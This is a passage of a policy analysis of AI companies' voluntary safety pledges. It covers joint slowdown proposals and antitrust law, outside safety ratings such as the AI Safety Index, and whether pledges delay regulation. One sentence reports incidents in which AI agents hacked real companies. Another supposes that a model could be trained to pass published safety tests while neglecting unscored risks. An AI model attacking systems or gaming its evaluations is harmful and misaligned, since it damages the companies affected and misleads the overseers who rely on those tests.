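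*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied "Dario is right". President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a joint body to test models before release, and that Musk wanted rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, to test one another's models. Public agreement of this kind raises p in the game but does not change the payoff for a company that agrees and then carries on.

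In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Limiting every company to the same pace could preserve the leader's advantage, so companies that are behind may want stricter limits for the leader or no limits for themselves.

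### Antitrust law

A deal between competitors to hold back products is normally illegal in the United States. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn some, including agreements to limit output, without hearing a justification. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause this way. Even if the court did weigh the benefits, it might not count safety among them. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself endangered the public.

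The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it, and other developers should stop work on similar models until someone finds a solution. Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, which carries the most legal risk. Companies make a formal agreement work by notifying rivals, checking on them and punishing those who break it, but these steps also help to prove that an agreement exists.

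On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

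The allegations could discourage even individual conditional pledges, although they do not prove an illegal agreement. If a company announces "we will if you will" and a rival accepts, plaintiffs could quote the announcement as evidence of an agreement.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that the companies were trying to shut out competitors, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included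 debate over whether companies needed special protection to slow the release of new capabilities together.

Felstead opposes a general exemption and favours a narrow one with conditions, or official guidance on when a court should weigh a pause's benefits. A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would remove most of the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Stopping would then be a legal requirement rather than a voluntary pledge. Amodei took a step toward this in November by proposing legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

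### What each arrangement needs

| Arrangement | What companies must observe | Who must take part | Antitrust permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause for loosening safeguards | A rival's dangerous model and its weak safeguards | One careless rival is enough | None, if OpenAI acts alone |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors | How well every relevant competitor contains its risks | All competitors with highly capable models | Probably none, if Anthropic acts alone |
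| A common commitment, as proposed for climate | One comparable measure for each party | Enough developers that outsiders cannot take the market | None for governments; companies would probably need guidance or a waiver |
| Joint pacing | Unreleased models and training inside each company | The leading developers, and eventually Chinese ones | A waiver or other government support for at least some parts |

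Pledges that let a company loosen its safeguards in response to rivals are the easiest to trigger, because a single rival model released with weak safeguards may be enough, and anyone can test a released model. To tighten safeguards together, companies need evidence about several rivals, including about models those rivals haven't released. A company can hide a training run far more easily than a product, so outsiders would need access to its internal work before its rivals could safely rely on its promise to slow down.

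## Outside ratings of AI companies over time

A company that wants to match careful rivals needs to know who they are. Since 2023, several nonprofit and university groups have tried to work this out by scoring AI companies' safety practices and publishing the results. Some also hope to shame low scorers into improving. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, writes in the summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that comparable scores create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

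If that pressure works, ratings could make pledges stricter and keep them from loosening again, without any treaty or law. Ratings over time could also show whether companies are becoming more careful. In practice, it is hard to tell from the scores whether either is happening, because the raters keep changing their tests and rely mostly on what companies choose to publish.

### The AI Safety Index, 2024 to 2026

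The first four editions of the institute's index are the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the *AI Safety Index* reports of July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. For each edition, the institute's staff collect evidence about each company and send it a questionnaire. Outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. An A+ counts as 4.3 points and an F as zero. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the six results.

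| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
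| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu AI, later Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Average of the six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

No company has scored above a C+. The average for the six companies rose for a year and then fell slightly.

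The average for all companies, however, fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026. About two-fifths of that drop comes from adding Mistral, which had the lowest score. Most of the rest comes from xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost about half a point, while the top three companies' scores hardly changed.

### Why the editions are hard to compare

In 2024 the institute rated companies on carbon offsets and military work, but by July 2025 it had dropped both. It brought back military use in July 2026 as one of two new indicators. Defence contracts that a company took on in 2025 were therefore unlikely to lower its grade until a year later.

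It has also moved indicators between areas. Lobbying on safety laws counted towards governance in July 2025 but towards information sharing by December. Over the same five months, Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B-, even though reviewers noted that it had shared more about its whistleblower policy. Moving the lobbying indicator may have caused part of that fall.

The reviewers also change. Two people left the panel between the last two editions and one joined. Not every reviewer grades every area, so a few people can decide a grade. Suppose four reviewers give a company 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, averaging 2.0, a C. If the strictest reviewer leaves and the others repeat their grades, the average rises to 2.33, a C+, even if the company has changed nothing. Reviewers also choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so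 outsiders cannot correct for changes in the panel or differences in weighting.

DeepSeek's score, which nearly tripled between July and December 2025, is perhaps the best example of a misleading trend. For the December edition, the institute gave reviewers a summary of China's AI regulations for the first time, because it worried that they had been judging Chinese companies by the Western practice of publishing voluntary policies. Reviewers then credited those companies with practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. DeepSeek may well have deserved the higher grade, but part of the rise probably came from what reviewers had learned about Chinese regulations.

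The scores would be hard to interpret even if the test had not changed. The institute asks reviewers to apply absolute standards, and they may reasonably expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's score has stayed within 0.03 points since July 2025. Its practices could have stayed the same, or they could have improved about as fast as reviewers' expectations rose. In the notation used earlier, the gap would be growing in the first case and roughly constant in the second.

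Letter grades also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points between the last two editions, but its grade dropped from a C+ to a C.

The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators and six reviewers. Meta's gain of 0.22 points and xAI's loss of 0.52 are large enough to take seriously. Meta had published a fuller safety framework and answered the survey for the first time, and xAI had stopped answering it.

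### How a grade can rise as a promise disappears

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework has improved with each edition, from D+ in 2024 to C, then C+, then B-. The rise to B- came after the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. One July 2026 reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urges Anthropic in its report to reverse it. But reviewers also judged the new framework the most detailed of the nine companies', with thresholds, models of how harm might occur, a named officer and outside reviews of its risk reports.

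Both judgements can be right, because an average grade, like a count of revisions, can fail to show the loss of an important promise. Finding out whether a particular promise has weakened therefore requires looking at the promise itself rather than the grade.

A framework's grade can also fall after the company tightens it. Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C after a revision that, by *Silent Revision*'s count, tightened or added far more terms than it loosened. Reviewers faulted the company for lacking measurable thresholds, an independent audit and a body with clear authority to halt a release. A framework can improve on its previous version and still be mediocre compared with what the risk requires.

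### An advocate as grader

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter rules and, as TIME notes, was behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large training runs. When the July 2025 grades came out, its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said they showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that only binding standards would be enough, a view that gives him a reason to welcome low grades.

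Reviewers award the grades, but the institute chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. They are also experts in the subject, and it would be odd to choose reviewers for having no strong views about AI risk. Still, a panel chosen by an AI industry trade association might have graded the companies more generously.

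Since December 2025, one indicator has rewarded companies for endorsing the institute's own statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could be careful without supporting that policy. The effect on the grades is small. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, full marks on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score, though that would have been enough to restore OpenAI's C+.

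Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models guard against a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which a company can hardly do once anyone can download the weights. Critics of open weights would answer that a safety rating ought to count this because the danger is real. But open weights do not explain most of Mistral's result. The company had neither published the safety framework it promised at Seoul nor answered the survey, and it could have done both while keeping its weights open.

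### Scoring the White House promises

Other researchers have asked the narrower question of whether companies did what they said they would. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, mostly by quoting the commitments. They then searched for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator by the end of 2024.

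The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent.

Seven companies had signed in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The six highest scorers all signed in the first round, and each scored at least 60 percent, while the other ten companies averaged less than 50 percent.

Signing early probably did not cause the higher scores. The top six companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all large developers with safety staff and many published documents. They are also members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers can share information about risks, which is one of the commitments. Some later signatories mainly use other companies' models, so promises to protect model weights barely apply to them. Inflection, the seventh company in the first round, did not reach the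 top six.

The pledge's text also changed between rounds. The July version covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best, so it applied even to companies far behind the leaders. The pledge therefore became modestly stricter in its second round, but the eight companies that accepted the wider scope did less than the July signatories, by this measure, to show that they had kept the pledge.

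Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, and the other five averaged a little over 50 percent.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public document, so a company that scored zero for weight security may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reports. The study therefore measures public evidence that companies kept their promises, which gives a minimum for how well they actually did.

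Scores of this kind also depend on how much a company promised. A company that keeps seven of ten promises scores 70 percent, while one that keeps all five of its easy promises scores 100 percent. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker, which checks companies against the Seoul promises, has the same limitation. A company that cared a lot about its compliance score could raise it by promising less.

Meta's ratings varied widely with the standard used. At the end of 2024, it was among the top six companies on the White House commitments, which were fairly easy to keep. Another group's AI Safety Index, published that December on evidence gathered up to late November, measured companies against what experts thought adequate and ranked Meta last of six, with an F.

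### Scoring frameworks and disclosures

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scores only the text of safety frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

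The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For example, if one company scores 80 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20 and 60, their averages are 45 and 40, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70. For the twelve real frameworks, this combined score was 54 percent, three times the median.

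That number is useful evidence against the excuse that nobody could do better yet, because at least one company has already accepted each of the terms involved. The gap was largest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. For instance, Anthropic describes in some detail an executive responsible for risk, while most of the twelve scored zero on having one, even though appointing one requires no scientific breakthrough. On analysing and evaluating risks, by contrast, even the combined best practices scored only 39 percent, which suggests that companies lack good methods as well as willingness.

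A company that adopted every leading practice might face a trade-off that the score does not reflect. Each practice may suit the products or size of the company that chose it, and following all of them could be much more burdensome than following any one.

SaferAI's researchers checked only whether a commitment was present, and they caution that a company may not act on what it has written.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' disclosure on 100 questions about matters such as a model's training data, the computing power used and how people use the model. Ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023, and fourteen averaged 58 on the same questions in May 2024. By December 2025 the average had fallen to 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney each at 14.

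The fall is harder to interpret than the rise. The 2025 edition added new questions and companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and these changes partly explain the lower average. But the fall is consistent with the view in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that progress on responsible AI has been uneven and has not kept pace with the technology's use.

| Rating | What it compares | Main evidence |
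|---|---|---|
| White House study | Companies' documented actions with their 2023 promises | Companies' own public documents |
| Seoul Tracker | Published frameworks with the Seoul promises | Framework texts |
| SaferAI | Framework texts with risk management in other industries | Framework texts |
| Transparency Index | Disclosures with a list of 100 questions | Public documents and companies' reports |
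| AI Safety Index | Documents, test results and incidents with experts' standards | Public documents, outside tests, news reports and a survey |

Only the AI Safety Index includes much direct evidence of conduct. Its section on current harms uses outside tests of how models behave, and since July 2026 it has also included incidents such as lawsuits over users' suicides. But the institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

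The ratings are not independent of one another either. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, and in 2024 it used the Transparency Index as an indicator. Agreement among these raters about a company is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

None of the ratings estimates what a company would have done without its pledge, so none measures depth. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about each part of it, and in particular whether they have changed anything because of it.

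### What rated firms do in other industries

The most relevant study of whether ratings change conduct comes from environmental policy. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel followed several hundred American companies, some of which received environmental ratings from KLD, a firm that advised ethical investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies received a first rating for reasons unrelated to any change in their behaviour. Companies that received poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The response was strongest among companies that had cheap ways to improve and among those in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from a good reputation.

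Like King and Lenox, Chatterji and Toffel could measure improvement using the emissions that American plants must report, rather than KLD's next rating, which a company might have raised by writing a better environmental policy. AI has no comparable record, so if a company's safety grade rises after a bad year, the grade itself is the main evidence that the company has improved.

A rating can also be less informative than it seems. In a 2009 study with David Levine, the same two researchers found that KLD's list of a company's environmental "concerns" somewhat predicted its later pollution and violations, but its list of "strengths" did not. The strengths included policies and programmes similar to those that earn credit in ratings of AI companies.

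Evidence from other fields is mixed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 percent. For years this was the standard example of a successful rating. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that a large salmonella outbreak had raised illness in southern California before the grades began, and that admissions also fell in nearby counties without any new grades.

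Ratings can make conduct worse. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues found that doctors and hospitals responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI company could similarly train a model to do well on a published safety test while neglecting risks that nobody scores, or run only the tests it expects the model to pass.

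If AI companies respond to ratings as the companies in Chatterji and Toffel's study did, they will probably make the cheap improvements first, such as publishing a policy. They are unlikely to hold back a profitable model to get a better grade.

### What AI companies changed after a rating

The clearest response to a rating so far is extra disclosure. For the May 2024 edition of the Transparency Index, the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of relying only on public material. Each developer revealed previously undisclosed information on about 17 of the 100 indicators, on average. The rating process directly prompted these disclosures. But companies have to disclose the facts again for each new model, and the 2025 scores suggest that many did not continue to do so.

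More companies also answer the AI Safety Index survey. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu engaged with its questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent links to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered the July 2025 survey, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in December (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Tegmark told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the higher response rate shows companies care.

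Companies may care more about the grade than about what it measures. In 2024 the institute lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company did not engage with the survey, and later editions counted responses as an indicator. The institute also cut the survey from 85 questions to 34, which made it much easier to answer. The trend stopped in July 2026, when Meta answered for the first time and xAI refused for the first time.

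Whistleblowing policies are the most likely example of a change in practice. In July 2025 the institute noted that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. By December, according to the institute's web edition of the index (2025), Anthropic had shared more details and promised to publish its policy soon. Anthropic had published the policy by July 2026.

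Of the four companies advised to publish their whistleblowing policies, only Anthropic had done so a year later, although Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some of their arrangements. The timing is consistent with the rating having prompted Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it did. California passed a law in September 2025 that protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, and other groups were also asking companies to publish their policies. OpenAI had published its policy earlier because journalists revealed that it had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and a low grade might not have had the same effect.

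Companies have mostly ignored the harder advice. In July 2025 the institute told Zhipu to publish the safety framework it had promised at Seoul and told DeepSeek to develop one. A year later, neither had done so. The institute also asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In July 2026 reviewers still found no explicit strategy, even at the three leading companies.

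High grades have not kept companies from dropping good practices either. In July 2025 reviewers praised Anthropic for being the only company to test, in trials with human participants, whether its models could help people create biological threats, and for not training its models on users' data. By December Anthropic had begun training on users' conversations by default, and its latest risk assessment included no human trial. Its grade for risk assessment nevertheless rose from C+ to B. The grade fell back to C+ in July 2026, when the institute reported that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model it was grading.

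## Whether voluntary pledges delay regulation

A company can tolerate a poor safety grade more easily than a law it dislikes. Some industries have written voluntary codes when a law looked likely, as the internet companies that founded the Global Network Initiative did. Some economists think companies regulate themselves just enough to keep legislators from regulating them. If they are right, voluntary pledges make binding regulation less likely or weaker, an effect called crowding out.

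### Heading off a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) turned this idea into a formal model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers who want a law against pollution must first organise, which takes time and money. They will do so only if the law would improve things enough to justify this. Companies can therefore keep them out of politics by voluntarily cutting some pollution, which leaves less for a law to achieve.

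Suppose a company could cut its pollution in five steps, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units to the people who live nearby. A law would require all five steps, worth 30 units in total, but winning it would take a campaign that costs the neighbours 13 units. If the company voluntarily takes the first step, the law would still add 20 units, so the neighbours campaign. If it also takes the second step, the law would add only 12, so they don't campaign, and the company avoids the last three steps. If the campaign cost only 5 units, the company would have to take four steps to prevent it, and if it cost 31, the company wouldn't have to take any.

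The neighbours are slightly better off with the voluntary cuts, which give them 18 units, than with the law, which would give them 30 but require them to spend 13 on the campaign, leaving 17. Maxwell and colleagues worked out when self-regulation benefits everyone, counting the money saved on political battles. But the benefit lasts only if the company keeps its promise. A factory that has installed filters will probably leave them in place, whereas an AI company can delete a promise from its website once campaigners have stopped pushing for a law.

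To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of toxic chemicals in American states, using membership of conservation groups as a sign of how easily people could organise. Companies reduced their releases more where membership had grown. This is reasonable evidence that the threat of regulation affects conduct, but weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, that voluntary cuts prevent laws. Places with many conservationists may also have more customers and employees who care about pollution. Lyon also acknowledges in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that companies may sometimes cut pollution because it saves them money.

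Self-regulation can also delay a law without preventing it. In a later model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), the option of self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but leads to delays. The regulator has some reason to wait if the company might act without being forced, and the company has some reason to wait to see whether the regulator is serious. When there is no active regulator, companies in the model regulate themselves to avoid or end boycotts, and campaigners gain from being able to pressure them directly. If a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and the same kind of pressure helps the companies and hurts the campaigners.

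### What a pledge is worth to a company

A simpler version of the theory leaves out the campaigners. Let L be what a law would cost a company, p₀ the chance of the law if the company makes no pledge, and p₁ the chance if it does. A pledge that costs c is worth making if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If a law would cost 100 and a pledge cuts the law's chance of passing from 50 to 10 percent, the pledge lowers the law's expected cost by 40, so it is worth making if it costs less than that. If the law had only a 15 percent chance without the pledge, and the pledge again cuts it to 10 percent, the pledge is worth making only if it costs less than 5.

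A company will usually stop well below the limit, because the first few promises do the most to calm legislators. In the following invented case, the company chooses how much to spend on its pledge.

| Cost of pledge | Chance of law | Pledge plus expected cost of law | The same total if the threat halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 30% | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 18% | 38 | 29 |
| 30 | 12% | 42 | 36 |
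| 40 | 10% | 50 | 45 |

The company does best by spending 20, half of the most it could spend without losing money. If a political change halves the chance of a law at every level, the company no longer gains by pledging. Pledges made for this reason should therefore get stricter as a law becomes more likely, and stop getting stricter, or weaken, as it becomes less likely. The product's danger affects these pledges only through its effect on legislators.

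A pledge can also save a company money by weakening a future law. If the chance of a law stays at 50 percent but the pledge persuades legislators to pass one that costs the company 60 instead of 100, the company saves 20 on average.

The theory also helps to explain why companies pledge in groups. Suppose six companies would each lose 100 from a law, and each company that pledges, at a cost of 10, lowers the chance of the law by 5 percentage points. A company that pledges alone spends 10 to cut its expected loss by 5, and its five rivals each get the same benefit without spending anything. If all six pledge, each spends 10 to cut its expected loss by 30. They therefore have good reason to sign together, but also to hope that the others will do most of the work of carrying out the pledges.

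### Do pledges change minds?

A pledge can prevent a law only by influencing people who would otherwise have pushed for one. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants read about voluntary environmental programmes, then gave their views on stricter government rules. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, particularly when every company in the industry had joined.

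A later attempt to reproduce the effect among the public mostly failed. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real promises to reduce plastic waste, and some learned whether the company supported or opposed a law requiring deposits on bottles. The promises made people think better of Coca-Cola but had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make the company noticeably better at persuading people to favour or oppose it.

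For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, as a subject on which people were less likely to have firm opinions. Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on the same subject. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 among participants who read about Walmart's efforts to limit these chemicals. Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test, in which the whole industry acts, and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who had shown that they took in the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

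Two opposite reactions may explain why the overall effects were so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, and people who thought so tended to support regulation less. But those who read about the efforts also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought that tended to support regulation more.

Criticism of a voluntary programme has little effect on support for laws. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens about plastic waste from shops or emissions from imported cars. Some read only about the industry's voluntary efforts, while others also read an article accusing the companies of exaggerating them. Those who read both texts rated the efforts' effectiveness 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than a group who read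 neither. The accusation did not significantly change support for binding limits or compulsory reports. Exposing a weak AI pledge may therefore damage a company's reputation without creating much demand for a law.

The average effect also combined different responses from the left and right. Left-leaning participants became less supportive of government intervention after reading about voluntary efforts. Right-leaning participants became slightly more supportive, though that increase could have been due to chance. NRP 73, the Swiss research programme on sustainable economics, summarised related work as showing that substantive private efforts can reduce public support for regulation. A shallow pledge may reassure people less than a serious one.

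All these studies tested environmental pledges, and the ones that found little effect surveyed only the general public. Even if an AI company's pledge didn't change voters' views, it could give a senator a reason to postpone a bill or lead a campaign group to focus on companies instead of Congress. Kim and colleagues point out that their results provide little evidence about direct lobbying or activists' choices. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on officials and activists, which Kim and colleagues did not repeat, are therefore more relevant to AI laws than the experiments on voters.

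### AI policy in Washington since 2023

The first White House pledges came while Congress was considering how to regulate AI. At the time, the linguist Emily Bender objected in Tech Brew (2023) that "we really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies". She wanted the government to regulate instead.

The US government imposed some binding requirements about three months after AI companies made voluntary pledges in July 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, how they protected model weights and what their red-teaming had found. Companies had promised in July to do the testing, and the order required them to give the government the results. The pledges did not prevent this order, but they probably did not cause it either,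 because the White House had said in July that it was already drafting one.

Congress passed no comparable law, and a president can cancel an executive order without its help. President Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. People who fear crowding out could argue that the pledges made legislation seem less urgent to Congress, and so left the reporting rules without a secure legal basis. However, Congress might well have done nothing about AI even without the pledges, because it has struggled to pass technology laws of any kind, including a general privacy law that members of both parties have wanted for years.

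The revocation made new federal rules much less likely, so the theory predicts that companies would stop tightening their pledges afterward. The next month, some companies were still publishing their first safety frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline. Over the following year or so, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival did, Google DeepMind removed the figure from its threshold for AI research, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. In explaining its change, Anthropic said that safety had gained little traction in federal policy. The timing fits the theory, but competition had also become fiercer. Anthropic also said it had hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, which is the opposite of trying to prevent regulation.

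Meanwhile, the threat of state regulation was growing. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of overriding state laws argued mainly that differing state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. They relied much less on the argument that voluntary pledges had made laws unnecessary.

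A federal ban on strict state AI laws would reduce the threat of regulation far more than most pledges could. If each of five large states independently has a 20 percent chance of passing such a law, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. A federal ban would reduce that chance to zero and remove much of the reason to make pledges that might placate state legislators. Companies and investors can also try to influence who writes the laws. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to a political group that favours candidates opposed to strict AI rules.

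States have continued to legislate despite voluntary pledges. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents in which AI agents hacked real companies "a warning shot to us all" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

### Self-policing as an argument against a law

The Trump administration relied more openly on voluntary measures in 2026. In June it issued Executive Order 14409, which set up the first federal process for reviewing frontier models but let companies decide whether to take part (Liu, 2026). Three months later six companies signed the White House accord, promising better internal controls and independent audits. They signed "as calls mount for tighter guardrails" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

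Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that frontier models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily. The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

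Critics see the accord as a poor substitute for a law. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

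The pre-emption theory explains the timing of the accord fairly well. Serious incidents and public alarm had made a law more likely, and the companies responded with a joint promise that nobody could enforce. But Trump had opposed federal legislation long before they signed. The accord gave him a better argument for a position he already held, so it probably changed the chance of a law in 2026 very little. It could matter more to undecided members of Congress, or under a later president more willing to sign a bill.

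Congressional leaders have given other reasons for the lack of a law. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made an earlier House task force's AI principles and legislative proposals obsolete, and that consensus had been "elusive". Neither reason depends on companies' pledges. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but if pledges had taken the place of a law, that would be an obvious reason to give.

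### Pledges as preparation for a law

Pledges may instead make laws easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with the European Union's AI Act and companies' safety frameworks, and describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". It finds a rough consensus on how to regulate frontier AI, but governments still disagree about definitions and scope, and such disagreements have often delayed legislation.

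Pledges could also help regulation. A company that has red-teamed its models for two years cannot easily tell legislators that red-teaming is impossible. Legislators can also borrow terms that engineers have already tried out, as several did when they required companies to publish safety frameworks.

A pledge can change what a company wants from legislators. Suppose a law would cost every developer 100, and one developer has already spent 30 of that on keeping a voluntary pledge. The law would cost it only another 70, while rivals that had spent nothing would pay the full 100. That developer has less reason to fight the law and may welcome it as a way to make those rivals catch up. Anthropic's support for legislation is consistent with this, though a company can also support a law because it expects a mild one.

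These effects fit the simple formula if the pledge can raise the chance of a law. If it raises the chance from 50 to 60 percent, a company that dislikes the law expects to lose 10 units on top of what the pledge costs. It would make the pledge only for some other reason, such as attracting staff or customers. The same pledge could raise the chance of a mild law and lower the chance of a strict one, so both readings could be partly right.

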